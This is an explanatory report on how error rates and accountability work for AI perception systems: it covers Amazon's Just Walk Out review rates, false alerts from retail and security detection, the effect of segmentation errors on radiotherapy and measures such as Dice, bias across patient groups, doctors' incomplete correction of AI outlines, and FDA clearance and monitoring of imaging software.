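Just Walk Out lets customers take products and leave without stopping at a till. Customers identify a payment method when they enter, and the system assigns each of them a temporary code. Amazon says the software uses cameras and other sensors, including weight sensors. The software detects when a hand touches a product on a shelf and adds the item to that customer's bill.

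The best-known figure on the reliability of Amazon's Just Walk Out system is that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review. It comes from The Information's *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, published in May 2023, and describes the system in mid-2022. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives the figure as 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50. If some sales were reviewed more than once, fewer than 70% of sales were reviewed.

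The figure became widely known only in April 2024, when Amazon began removing the system from its large Fresh grocery shops. The figure was nearly two years old by then, but Entrepreneur wrote that The Information had reported it that week and described the reviewers as off-site cashiers. The Information later described how its story became distorted as it spread. It had originally reported that more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions.

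Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work. In 2024 it denied reports that the system relied on people watching remotely, and said that staff did not watch live video to produce receipts. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that this idea was "misleading and inaccurate". The company also said that staff validated the small minority of shopping visits in which the software could not determine what the customer had bought. These statements may be consistent with The Information's figure, because checking a recording afterwards is different from watching live, and the review rate may have fallen after 2022. Amazon did not publish a figure that would settle the matter.

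Amazon replaced Just Walk Out in its Fresh shops with Dash Carts, trolleys that identify products as customers add them and show a running total on a screen. Amazon said that people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see what they were spending. The screen also lets customers notice errors before they pay. Cost may have mattered too. One of Just Walk Out's inventors told Fortune (2024) that the system's cost depends on a shop's floor area, while the cost of carts depends on the number of shoppers. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) reports that experts thought the system was not improving fast enough to be cost-effective.

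Just Walk Out is still in use, mainly in small shops that other companies run. In April 2024 Amazon counted more than 140 such sites, including stadiums, airports and hospitals, in four countries. In January 2026 it announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops, and said more than 360 sites in five countries were using the technology. New ones continue to open. In September 2026, VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported on one at a college in Washington state.

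### What a review rate measures

A review rate is the share of sales that staff check, which can differ from the software's error rate. Suppose staff review 700 of 1,000 sales (the other numbers here are invented). If they correct 35 and the remaining 300 sales are all correct, the software's error rate was 3.5%. If they correct 350, it was at least 35%. The customer's risk of a wrong bill depends on the errors among the 300 unreviewed sales and those that reviewers overlook or introduce.

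A company can also cut its review rate without improving its software, by lowering the confidence threshold for automatic billing. More errors will then reach customers. A fall from 700 reviews to 50 is therefore an improvement only if receipts are at least as accurate as before.

Larger baskets are more likely to need review. If the software flags 11% of items as doubtful, independently, and any flagged item triggers a review, staff have to review about 70% of ten-item baskets but only 30% of three-item ones. Keeping reviews to 50 per 1,000 ten-item baskets would require the software to flag only about one item in 200. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether its reviews worked this way, but the calculation shows why a system that works adequately in a stadium kiosk may work poorly in a supermarket.

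### False alerts and wrongful accusations

In 2020, WIRED reported that Walmart employees had complained about Everseen software meant to detect unscanned items at self-checkouts. The employees said it flagged innocent behaviour and missed theft, and they made a video to demonstrate its failures. They also worried that false alerts made staff approach customers unnecessarily during the pandemic. Walmart said it had improved the system and reduced alerts. The complaints show that false alerts occurred, but they don't measure how often.

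The best-documented harm in shops comes from face matching. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the company's system produced thousands of false matches with a watchlist of suspected offenders. It said staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or accused them in front of others, and in one shop stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

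According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, added poor-quality pictures to the watchlist and did not track false matches. A single watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 shops across the country. One person could not have visited them all, so checking for matches in distant cities would have exposed the error. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

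Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. The case is weak evidence about how often product detectors make mistakes, because recognising faces is a different task. But if a detector wrongly reports an unscanned item, the resulting accusation could harm a customer in much the same way.

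A correct match can also lead to a false accusation. In 2025 staff at two Home Bargains shops in Manchester made a woman leave after a system called Facewatch recognised her. The match was correct, but the shop had put her on the watchlist for stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. Testing the network would not have revealed this error.

A false detection on a security camera can do serious harm. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system from the company Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore. He had been holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him before finding that he was unarmed.

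The school district's security staff had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert maintained that the system had worked as intended because it had flagged a possible gun for people to check. That is a reasonable description of one component, but the process as a whole still sent armed police to a boy who had a snack, not a gun. In a shop, a cancellation likewise has to reach everyone who received the alert, and guards should wait for the review before they approach anybody.

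### Checks inside the shop

Customers can find mistakes on their receipts, but mostly those that cost them money. Suppose that, of 1,000 receipts, 20 list an item the customer didn't take and 30 omit an item the customer did take. If half the overcharged customers ask for a refund and nobody reports an omitted item, the shop learns of only ten of the 50 errors. Stock counts can reveal that items are missing, but not whether the cause was a software error, theft or breakage.

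Weight sensors can catch some of the cameras' errors. If a shelf becomes 400 grams lighter, someone has probably taken a 400-gram tin, even if a shoulder blocked the camera's view. But the sensor can't distinguish tomato soup from mushroom soup in tins of the same weight, or identify which of two customers took one. Scales at a self-checkout can also reveal an extra item in the bag, but they can raise false alarms when a customer puts down a handbag.

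Staff review works best when the reviewer sees the evidence and has time to reject an alert. The New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island required two trained employees to confirm each face match during a six-month trial in 25 shops in 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported that the system scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat scans, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them (69%). Even with this check, staff in Rotorua wrongly identified a customer as someone banned from the shop, which the company attributed to human error.

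Before relying on alerts, a shop can run the software silently and audit a random sample of baskets. Once staff act on the alerts, the shop should also count how many people they approach, how many of those people had done nothing wrong and how long a correction takes. Those numbers measure the harm more directly than the detector's precision does.

### Law, standards and accuracy claims

No retail standard appears to set a maximum rate of misread products or false theft alerts. The nearest equivalent in the United States is a price check, in which state inspectors compare shelf and till prices for a sample of products. Under the model procedure, a shop passes if at least 98% are correct. The check covers the prices of correctly scanned products, so it doesn't measure whether a camera can recognise them. A 98% threshold would also be loose for recognition, because if errors were independent,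 about 21.5% of 12-item baskets would contain at least one mistake.

General laws still apply to object detection in shops. Charging customers for items they didn't take can breach consumer law, and the FTC treated Rite Aid's lack of safeguards as an unfair practice. European privacy law covers video of identifiable people and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's AI Act classes systems that identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk. It requires their makers to declare the systems' accuracy but sets no minimum. Software that only recognises products is generally not in that class.

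A declared accuracy can still mislead if the supplier chooses a denominator that makes the error rate look small. In the New Zealand trial, staff did not confirm 534 alerts. That is an error rate of about 0.0002% across 226 million scans, which a supplier could advertise as more than 99.999% accuracy. But it is 31% of alerts, the figure that matters to staff deciding whether to stop someone. Neither figure includes the people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

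Many commercial claims are not about accuracy. Amazon's description of its shop technology reports a 98% customer satisfaction rating for Dash Cart and an 85% increase in transactions at one stadium shop, but not the share of receipts that were correct. No independently measured error rate appears to be public for Just Walk Out, for product recognition at working checkouts or for alerts about unscanned items. The closest available evidence is from tests by Wei, Goldman and Yao and their colleagues, but these tested research networks on selected images. A shop that needs an error rate for a commercial system has to measure it itself or require an independent test in the contract.

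## Errors in medical image segmentation

*Age Encoded Adversarial Learning for Pediatric CT Segmentation* (Heidari Gheshlaghi, Kan et al., 2024) lists diagnosis, disease monitoring, surgical preparation and radiotherapy planning among the uses of organ outlines on CT scans. In each case, someone turns the outline into a number, a map or a treatment plan, and that step can magnify a small error.

If a round tumour is 20 mm across and the outline runs 1 mm inside its true edge, the measured volume is (9/10)³, or 73%, of the real one. A network that draws outlines 1 mm tighter on images from a new scanner could therefore make a stable tumour appear to shrink by more than a quarter, and a doctor might continue a treatment that isn't working.

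Doctors use heart outlines to measure the volumes of the ventricles, as *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) explains. From these they calculate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. If the ventricle holds 150 ml when full and 60 ml after contracting, the ejection fraction is 60%. If the outline makes the second volume 10 ml too large, the calculated fraction falls to 53%. In surgery, a missing detail may matter more than an error in volume. A surgeon who plans to remove part of a liver needs to know where the veins run, and an outline with the right total volume can still leave one out.

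### From a wrong outline to a wrong dose

To plan radiotherapy, a doctor outlines the clinical target volume, which is the tumour plus nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells. Software adds a margin for movement and positioning errors. It then shapes the beams to give this larger region the prescribed dose while sparing the organs around it, which also need outlines. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that prescribed 70 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in 35 sessions for prostate cancer. The margin was typically 5 to 10 mm, but only 5 to 6 mm at the back, where the rectum is.

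Suppose a network's outline stops 8 mm short of the back of the prostate and nobody notices. With a 5 mm margin, a 3 mm strip of prostate lies outside the planned region. If the dose is 95% of the prescription at the edge of that region and falls by 5 percentage points per millimetre beyond it (an invented figure), the outermost tissue gets 80%. Because the error is repeated in all 35 sessions, that tissue receives a total of 56 gray instead of 70. The plan can still pass its checks, because the software calculates the dose to the outlined region and not to the actual prostate.

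If an outline extends 8 mm too far back, part of the rectum receives the full dose. Checking the plan against the rectum's own dose limits may reveal the error, but only if the rectum is outlined correctly.

Arjmandi and colleagues made radiotherapy plans for outlines agreed by three specialists. The same beams gave lower coverage of both the outlines that individual oncologists had drawn and those they had corrected. When the researchers made a new plan for each set of outlines, every plan met the hospital's criteria. This is reassuring only if they judged each plan against the agreed outlines, since a plan normally suits the outline it was made for. The hospital also used a simple four-beam arrangement. According to *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of deep learning based auto‐segmentation*, newer techniques let the dose fall more steeply around the target, which makes the position of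 the outline more important.

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of dose in online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer. Before each session, software redraws the target to follow the bladder's changing shape. It shifts the earlier target outline onto a new scan, guided by organ outlines drawn by a network. The study examined 13 regions where two methods of shifting the outline disagreed by more than 5 mm.

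For the tissue that the worse method left out, the researchers calculated the equivalent uniform dose, an average that gives most weight to the points with the lowest dose because surviving cancer cells can regrow. The formula is (mean of dᵃ)^(1/a), where d is the dose at each point and a was set to −20. If half the tissue gets 100% of the dose and half gets 80%, the ordinary average is 90% but the equivalent uniform dose is 83%. With a 3 mm margin, the equivalent uniform dose was below 95% of the prescribed dose in 38% of the regions. After doctors had corrected the outlines, it was below 95% in 23% of regions with a 3 mm margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. Wider margins can therefore compensate for outline errors, but they also expose more healthy tissue to radiation.

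These regions were small, with a median size of 1.4% of the target. Guberina and colleagues expect random errors to partly even out over many sessions, but an error in the same place each time would not.

### What the Dice score hides

The Dice score counts voxels, so large structures dominate it. Suppose a patient has a lesion of 10,000 voxels, which the network outlines perfectly, and another of 100 voxels, which it misses. Dice is 2 × 10,000 / (10,100 + 10,000), or 0.995, although the network missed half the lesions. The small lesion could be a new metastasis, which would change the treatment, but missing it barely lowers the score.

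The same boundary error also lowers the Dice score more in a small structure. A sphere drawn with a radius one voxel too short scores 0.68 if its true radius is 5 voxels and 0.97 if it is 50. In *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by moving every boundary in hand-drawn MRI outlines from 50 people by 1 mm. Average Dice was 0.97 for the liver, 0.89 for the pancreas and 0.72 for the right adrenal gland. With a 3 mm shift, the adrenal gland scored 0.35.

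A real network tested on scans from the same population had Dice scores of 0.97 for the liver and 0.87 for the pancreas, close to what a uniform 1 mm error would give. So its lower score for the pancreas may be mostly due to the organ's size and shape. A single pass mark for every organ, such as a Dice score of 0.9, would be too strict for small organs and too lenient for large ones.

### Boundary, lesion and dose measures

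Boundary measures use the distance between the predicted edge and the true one. In this invented example, 980 of 1,000 evenly spaced points on a network's outline are 1 mm from the true edge. The other 20 belong to a spur that reaches 15 mm into a neighbouring organ:

| Measure | What it reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | Average over all points | 1.28 mm |
| Hausdorff distance | The largest distance | 15 mm |
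| 95th percentile Hausdorff distance | The distance that 95% of points do not exceed | 1 mm |
| Normalised surface distance, 2 mm tolerance | Share of the boundary within the tolerance | 98% |

Only the Hausdorff distance reveals the spur, but a single stray voxel can also make it large. Many researchers therefore use the 95th percentile, which the spur does not affect. Someone checking outlines for radiotherapy also needs to check the largest distance or look at the worst cases.

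When patients have several lesions, the tester can decide how much overlap counts as finding a lesion, then count how many the network found and how many it marked where there were none. In the example with two lesions, the detection rate is 50%. Some studies score only whole scans. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a scan as positive for pancreatic cancer if the network marked more than a fixed number of tumour voxels. Under this rule, a scan that contains a tumour can count as correctly detected even if the network marked the wrong part of it.

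For radiotherapy, the most direct test is to make a treatment plan from the network's outlines and calculate the dose that the correctly outlined organs would receive. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* cites a finding that 99.1% of studies of automatic contouring report geometric agreement but only 23.1% report the effect on dose.

Geometric agreement is a poor guide to how an outlining error affects radiation dose. A small error where the dose falls steeply can greatly change the dose to a salivary gland, and so the risk of a permanently dry mouth, while barely changing the Dice score. A larger error in a region of even, low dose may have no effect. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* makes this point and cites a study of 20 patients in which geometric scores had little or no correlation with dose differences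 for most organs. Most doses in that study also did not differ significantly when the network's outlines were used, so a mediocre Dice score does not prove that an outline would harm the patient.

*Metrics Reloaded*, a framework developed by Maier-Hein and colleagues with more than 70 experts, recommends choosing measures to fit the medical problem. Häntze and colleagues summarise its default for segmentation as Dice or IoU, plus a boundary measure when the task needs one. For a single organ near a radiotherapy target, that would mean Dice and a surface measure whose tolerance suits the treatment margin. For scattered brain metastases, the number found and the number of false alarms should come first. If doctors will use only the volume of a ventricle, the tester should also report the volume error in millilitres.

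### nnU-Net and its rivals

nnU-Net configures a U-Net for a new collection of scans. It uses properties such as the type of scan and the spacing of the voxels to set how the scans are resized, how large a block is processed at once and how many blocks are used in each training step. It usually trains five networks, each with a different fifth of the scans held back, and combines their outputs.

Most of the leading designs reported to beat nnU-Net did not do so when Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retrained them with the same limit on computer memory. The many papers reporting such gains had often compared a large new network with a small or badly configured U-Net, and had used a median of only three datasets. U-Mamba's reported gain, for example, came from changes other than its Mamba layers, which process a scan as a sequence and keep a running summary of it.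 The network scored 86.2 Dice points on kidney tumours with those layers and 86.0 without them.

Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, tested nine well-known transformer designs, most of which also contain convolutions. Replacing the transformer part with a step that does nothing cost six of them less than 3% of their performance, so convolution was doing most of the work. More data did not rescue them. With training sets of up to 1,000 scans, only one of the nine, CoTr, ever overtook the U-Net. Wald and colleagues then built PrimusV2, which depends much more on its transformer and performs about as well as the best convolutional networks:

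| Network | Main design | Kidneys and tumours (2024) | Abdominal organs (2024) | Mean of nine datasets (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | Convolutional | 86.0 | 88.6 | 80.7 |
| nnU-Net, larger version | Convolutional | 88.2 | 89.4 | 81.5 |
| MedNeXt | Convolutional | 88.3 | 89.6 | 81.7 |
| CoTr | Mixed | 84.6 | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| SwinUNETR | Mixed | 81.3 | 83.8 | 76.2 |
| PrimusV2 | Transformer | – | – | 81.4 |

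The scores are Dice coefficients multiplied by 100. Both studies come from the group behind nnU-Net, so the tie with a transformer is more convincing than another win for convolution would have been. PrimusV2 still uses a few convolutional layers to prepare its input. Removing its transformer lowered its score by about five points.

Two newer comparisons found different architectures to be best. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026), a convolutional network beat three transformers. In *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2026), two Mamba networks did best on brain tumours, although one of them, SegMamba, had averaged only 79.1 in the tests by Wald and colleagues. Isensee and colleagues also found that BraTS, a popular brain tumour dataset, hardly distinguishes between good methods. A hospital choosing between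 the leading designs would learn more from testing them on its own scans.

### Results by hospital, scanner and disease

*A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI* reports that an nnU-Net that outlined the prostate on MRI had a Dice score of 0.971 in internal validation, but 0.923 and 0.955 at two outside institutions. In the outside test, the score was 0.945 for patients without significant cancer and 0.911 for those with high-risk cancer, who most need an accurate outline. Scanner strength made little difference (0.935 for 3 tesla and 0.928 for 1.5). Hospitals differ in both scanners and patients, so these figures can't isolate the cause of the lower scores outside.

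A network can become less accurate on small structures while remaining accurate on large organs. *Automatic segmentation of liver structures in multi-phase MRI* describes tests on 47 scans from scanners other than the main source of the data. nnU-Net scored 0.97 for the whole liver and 0.83 for the hepatic veins. Swin UNETR scored 0.92 for the liver, but its score for the hepatic veins fell from 0.65 to 0.51. A surgeon who saw only the whole-liver score would not know that the vein map had become unreliable.

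The systematic review *Deep learning for MRI-based acute and subacute ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation* found a mean Dice score of 0.71 in single-centre studies and 0.60 in multi-centre ones. Mean scores also ranged from 0.38 to above 0.8 depending on the public dataset, so the number of centres may not explain the lower multi-centre score. In five of seven studies that allowed a direct comparison, the network performed worse on external data.

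*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the FeTS challenge, a brain tumour segmentation competition and the broadest test across hospitals. The organisers sent the networks to 32 institutions so that the scans never had to leave the hospitals. Of these institutions, 24 had supplied no training data. The networks did well on average but worse at some institutions, and even the top-ranked network failed on some patients. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current networks may need adapting to each institution before wide use.

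Chen and colleagues ran 12 tumour segmentation networks on scans from six sources. The best F1 scores were about 70% to 74% at three sources and only 30% to 35% at the other three. Differences in how common tumours were could explain much of this gap. Judging by the published rates, tumours were present in about 85% of scans from patients aged 60 to 80 in E-Coast, an American collection, but in only 10% of one group of scans from northern California. A network that finds 71% of tumours and wrongly flags 9% of healthy scans has an F1 score of 57% if tumours are present in 10% of scans and 79% if they are present in half.

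The detection rate does not depend on how common tumours are, and it differed clearly between scanning protocols. In northern California, a network called MedNeXt found 71% of tumours on scans timed for contrast dye to reach the veins, but 14% on scans without dye. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had only about 28 and 36 tumours, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

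### Differences by age, race and sex

Networks trained on adults can fail badly on small children. The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* cites organ segmentation models that scored 0.80 to 0.92 in adults but 0.07 to 0.65 in children under about two. The scores of TotalSegmentator, a widely used tool, fell less, from 0.81 in adults to 0.73 in children overall.

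A difference in organ size alone could explain a modest drop in Dice score. A 1 mm error all round gives a sphere of radius 20 mm a Dice of 0.92 and one of radius 10 mm a Dice of 0.84. Size can't explain a score of 0.07, which means the network largely missed the organ. In one of the reviewed studies, retraining with children's scans raised the scores to between 0.78 and 0.97. In *Trade‐off of different deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation approaches for treatment planning*, commercial software trained on adults averaged 0.71 to 0.73 on children, but was still useful for small organs in the head, which change less with age.

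Age also matters among adults. On the E-Coast scans, nnU-Net found 52% of pancreatic tumours in patients aged 20 to 40 and 76% in those aged 60 to 80. Chen and colleagues suggest that younger patients' smaller organs make tumours harder to separate from their surroundings. They also report very poor results for Black patients and Pacific Islanders in a Stanford collection, but the published percentages are consistent with only two tumours in the first group and one in the second, which is far too few to show a racial difference.

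The evidence of racial bias is stronger for heart MRI. *A systematic study of race and sex bias* varied the make-up of the training data and found that networks did significantly better on whichever racial group was in the majority. Changing the share of women made no significant difference.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024) compared scans of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched by age and sex. A classifier could tell the groups apart with 96% accuracy from the images but only 74% from the expert outlines, so most of the difference was in the images. Accuracy was still 91% with the heart blurred out, but fell to 55%, close to guessing, on images cropped tightly around the heart. Heat maps suggested that the classifier relied on fat under the skin and imaging artefacts, which resemble the shortcuts in chest X-rays.

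When Lee and colleagues then trained nnU-Net on cropped images, the gap in Dice between the groups shrank but remained significant. They also checked whether health or scanning conditions could explain the gap. Among Black participants, the year of the scan was the strongest predictor of Dice, which suggests that race may not be the whole explanation. Whatever its cause, the gap still gives some patients worse measurements.

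Häntze and colleagues later found that organ size affects comparisons of Dice scores between men and women. Women's organs are smaller on average, so the same boundary error lowers their scores more. With a 1 mm error, the difference was about 0.03 for small structures, 0.01 for medium ones and close to zero for the liver and lungs. A gap of 0.03 for a small gland may therefore not reflect any difference in the network's accuracy. Measuring the boundary error in millimetres would show whether it does. The same caution applies to any comparison of groups with different organ sizes.

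### When experts disagree

These scores are measured against an expert's outline as if it were the truth, but experts disagree. In the study by Arjmandi and colleagues, two oncologists outlined the same prostates by hand, and their outlines had an average Dice of only 0.78. When each oncologist outlined the same patients again at least two weeks later, the Dice between their first and second outlines was only 0.86 for one oncologist and 0.83 for the other.

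Two papers can report different Dice scores for equally good networks if they use the experts' markings differently. For example, if two experts each mark 100 voxels and agree on 80 of them, a network that marks exactly those 80 scores 0.89 against either expert, 1.00 against the region both marked, and 0.80 against everything that either marked. *Whole anterior visual pathway segmentation from high-resolution MRI using artificial intelligence* tested against everything that either expert marked and notes that this lowers Dice.

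*Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, which tested commercial software on 120 cases, found that its brainstem contours often needed small corrections at the top and bottom. The evaluators attributed such inconsistencies mainly to different rules about where a structure ends. Training on more scans would not resolve these inconsistencies unless the hospital and the developer used the same rule.

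A network's score is easier to interpret when compared with the agreement between experts on the same scans. *Pooled two-cohort MRI body composition phenotyping with open-source deep learning* reports agreement of 0.937 between human readers on 50 scans and 0.908 between the network and those readers. The network was close to the readers but not yet interchangeable with them. If experts agree at only 0.78, a network that scores 0.95 against one of them has probably learned that person's habits, and the extra 0.17 is not evidence that it is more accurate than the other expert.

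### Correcting a proposed outline

Radiotherapy systems generally require a doctor to review the software's outlines, so their safety depends on how well doctors correct the software's errors. The expected benefit is speed. At the Mayo Clinic, as described earlier, the median turnaround was less than half as long when the network produced a draft as when it failed, though the scans on which it failed may also have been harder to outline by hand.

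Guberina and colleagues tested how many errors doctors catch. Thirteen doctors each corrected bladder target outlines without knowing which method had made them. To set the true position, the researchers lined up an earlier scan using nearby landmarks such as bone and copied its outline, so the result did not depend on another doctor's opinion.

On average, 70% of the software's error remained after doctors corrected its outlines, so an edge that started 10 mm out of place would end up about 7 mm out. The best doctor left 43% of the error, and the worst did not reduce it overall. Doctors with more than two years' experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less error than those with less experience. In 119 of 169 comparisons, doctors made larger changes to the outline that started out worse, but they generally did not change it enough, and in 151 of the 169 it was still worse after correction.

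The researchers had chosen regions with large errors, which might make doctors look worse than they are in routine work. But on the rest of the outline, about 75% of the difference between two methods also remained after correction. The study covers one hospital and one kind of treatment. The researchers recommend that treatment margins allow for errors that reviewers leave uncorrected.

Outlines drafted by software can also make doctors agree more without making their final outlines more accurate. Arjmandi and colleagues gave two oncologists drafts from commercial software based on U-Nets. Agreement on the prostate rose from a Dice score of 0.78 to 0.89, and the 95th percentile distance between their outlines fell from 15.9 mm to 4.7 mm. But for the prostate and rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer to the specialists' agreed version than outlines drawn by hand. The oncologists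 may have trusted the drafts too much or judged the remaining differences too small to matter.

One older study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, found no such bias. Oncologists accepted 89 of 96 corrected automatic outlines and 85 of 96 hand-drawn ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, the study could have detected only a large effect. It also recorded whether doctors found an outline acceptable, a measure that would miss wrong outlines the doctors trusted.

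Evidence from other tasks suggests that the problem is general. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, which is probably more often than a product in use would be, so the effect may differ in size in hospitals.

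*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists possible countermeasures, such as showing doctors where the software is uncertain and training them on situations where it is unreliable. Automatic quality checks can also flag doubtful outlines.

Incomplete correction also distorts later tests. If a network's edge is off by 10 mm and the doctor moves it 3 mm closer to the true position, a developer who treats the corrected outline as the truth will measure an error of 3 mm instead of 10. If the developer then trains the next version on that outline, the new version will learn most of the old mistake. Test outlines collected during silent running, when doctors don't see the network's output, avoid this problem.

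## How medical imaging software is approved and monitored

A medical segmentation product starts with a statement of its intended use. Suppose a company wants to sell software that drafts outlines of the prostate, bladder and rectum on CT scans of adult men, for a specialist to correct before radiotherapy. The statement of intended use sets the operating conditions and largely determines how much evidence regulators will want. If the drafts went straight into treatment plans without a specialist's review, the company would be making a much stronger claim.

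### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Most imaging software reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kind of safety question.

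For the prostate software, the predicate might be an older program that outlines the same organs by matching each scan to hand-drawn examples. The company could run its network on a few hundred stored scans, compare the outlines with experts' outlines, and argue that they match at least as closely as the predicate's do. This makes modest improvements cheap to bring to market. But a company can show equivalence to an older product without showing that either one improves treatment.

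Besides 510(k), the FDA has two other routes. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of authorized AI devices. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614.

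The software company IntuitionLabs dates this version of the list to 4 September 2026, with the latest decision on 29 June. It also reports the FDA's caution that the list is incomplete because it relies on AI-related terms in public summaries. The total covers far more than segmentation and does not show how many of the products hospitals use.

The public evidence for these devices is often limited. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes an analysis by the cardiologist George Siontis and colleagues of 903 devices authorized up to August 2024. A clinical performance study was available for 505 (56%). For almost a quarter of the devices, the company stated that it had done no such study, and for nearly a fifth, the documents did not specify. Of the 505 studies, 38% were retrospective, meaning they used existing records, and the design of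 many others was not stated. Only 29% reported results by sex and 23% by age.

The FDA may have seen more than this. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency leaves most of what companies submit out of its public listing. A hospital that wants to know how the prostate software performs on older men or on a particular make of scanner therefore has to ask the company.

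Prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, are rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three devices had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but it would have to have missed hundreds for such trials to be common. A trial that counts deaths would be excessive for many of these products. For a tool that drafts organ outlines, a study of the radiation dose each organ receives would be more practical.

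### Updating a model within agreed limits

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow if developers want to retrain a network every year. The company can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the company can then make those changes without applying again.

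The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the version issued in August 2025, which covers all three routes to market and explains when a change still requires a new submission. A plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. For the prostate software, it might divide changes like this:

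| Proposed change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrain on scans from two more makes of scanner | Covered, if results on every scanner stay within the agreed limits |
| Replace the network with a smaller, faster one | Covered only if the plan describes the change and its tests |
| Outline organs in women | New submission, because the intended use changes |
| Send outlines to treatment planning without correction | New submission, because nobody would check the drafts |

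Limits on how much an update may lower performance should be measured against a fixed version of the product. If each update may have a Dice score up to 0.01 below the previous version's, five updates can lower the score from 0.90 to 0.85 without any update exceeding the limit. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally cleared prevents this.

The FDA agrees to the plan but does not review the results of each covered update before release. Hospitals therefore need the company to announce every new version and provide its test results, so they can repeat some of their own tests before using it.

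### Unfinished guidance on monitoring

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to use. The 67-page draft covers subjects such as data, risk and the user interface, and includes examples of what to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to the Federal Register notice, the draft is "not final nor is it for implementation at this time".

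Finishing the draft guidance was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. It is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The guidance was apparently still a draft in early December. Even final guidance contains recommendations and is not legally binding on companies.

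In September 2025, the FDA asked hospitals and companies how they measure performance in use, what prompts them to investigate and how they respond to a decline. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that most evaluation relies on retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

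The request proposed no rule or guidance on monitoring, and none appears to have followed. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that covers monitoring after release, but only for devices that use generative AI. Mesko found no authorized device of that kind as of September. The only new draft on the FDA's priority lists for fiscal 2027 is also about generative AI. The company selling the prostate software therefore still works under the general rules for medical devices.

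Most device makers want the FDA to monitor AI-assisted devices under its existing quality management rules. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed argues that the FDA should do this instead of building a separate system for AI. Another association, MDMA, points out that the rules already require companies to track feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and improve them. The device maker Olympus adds that companies already study device logs.

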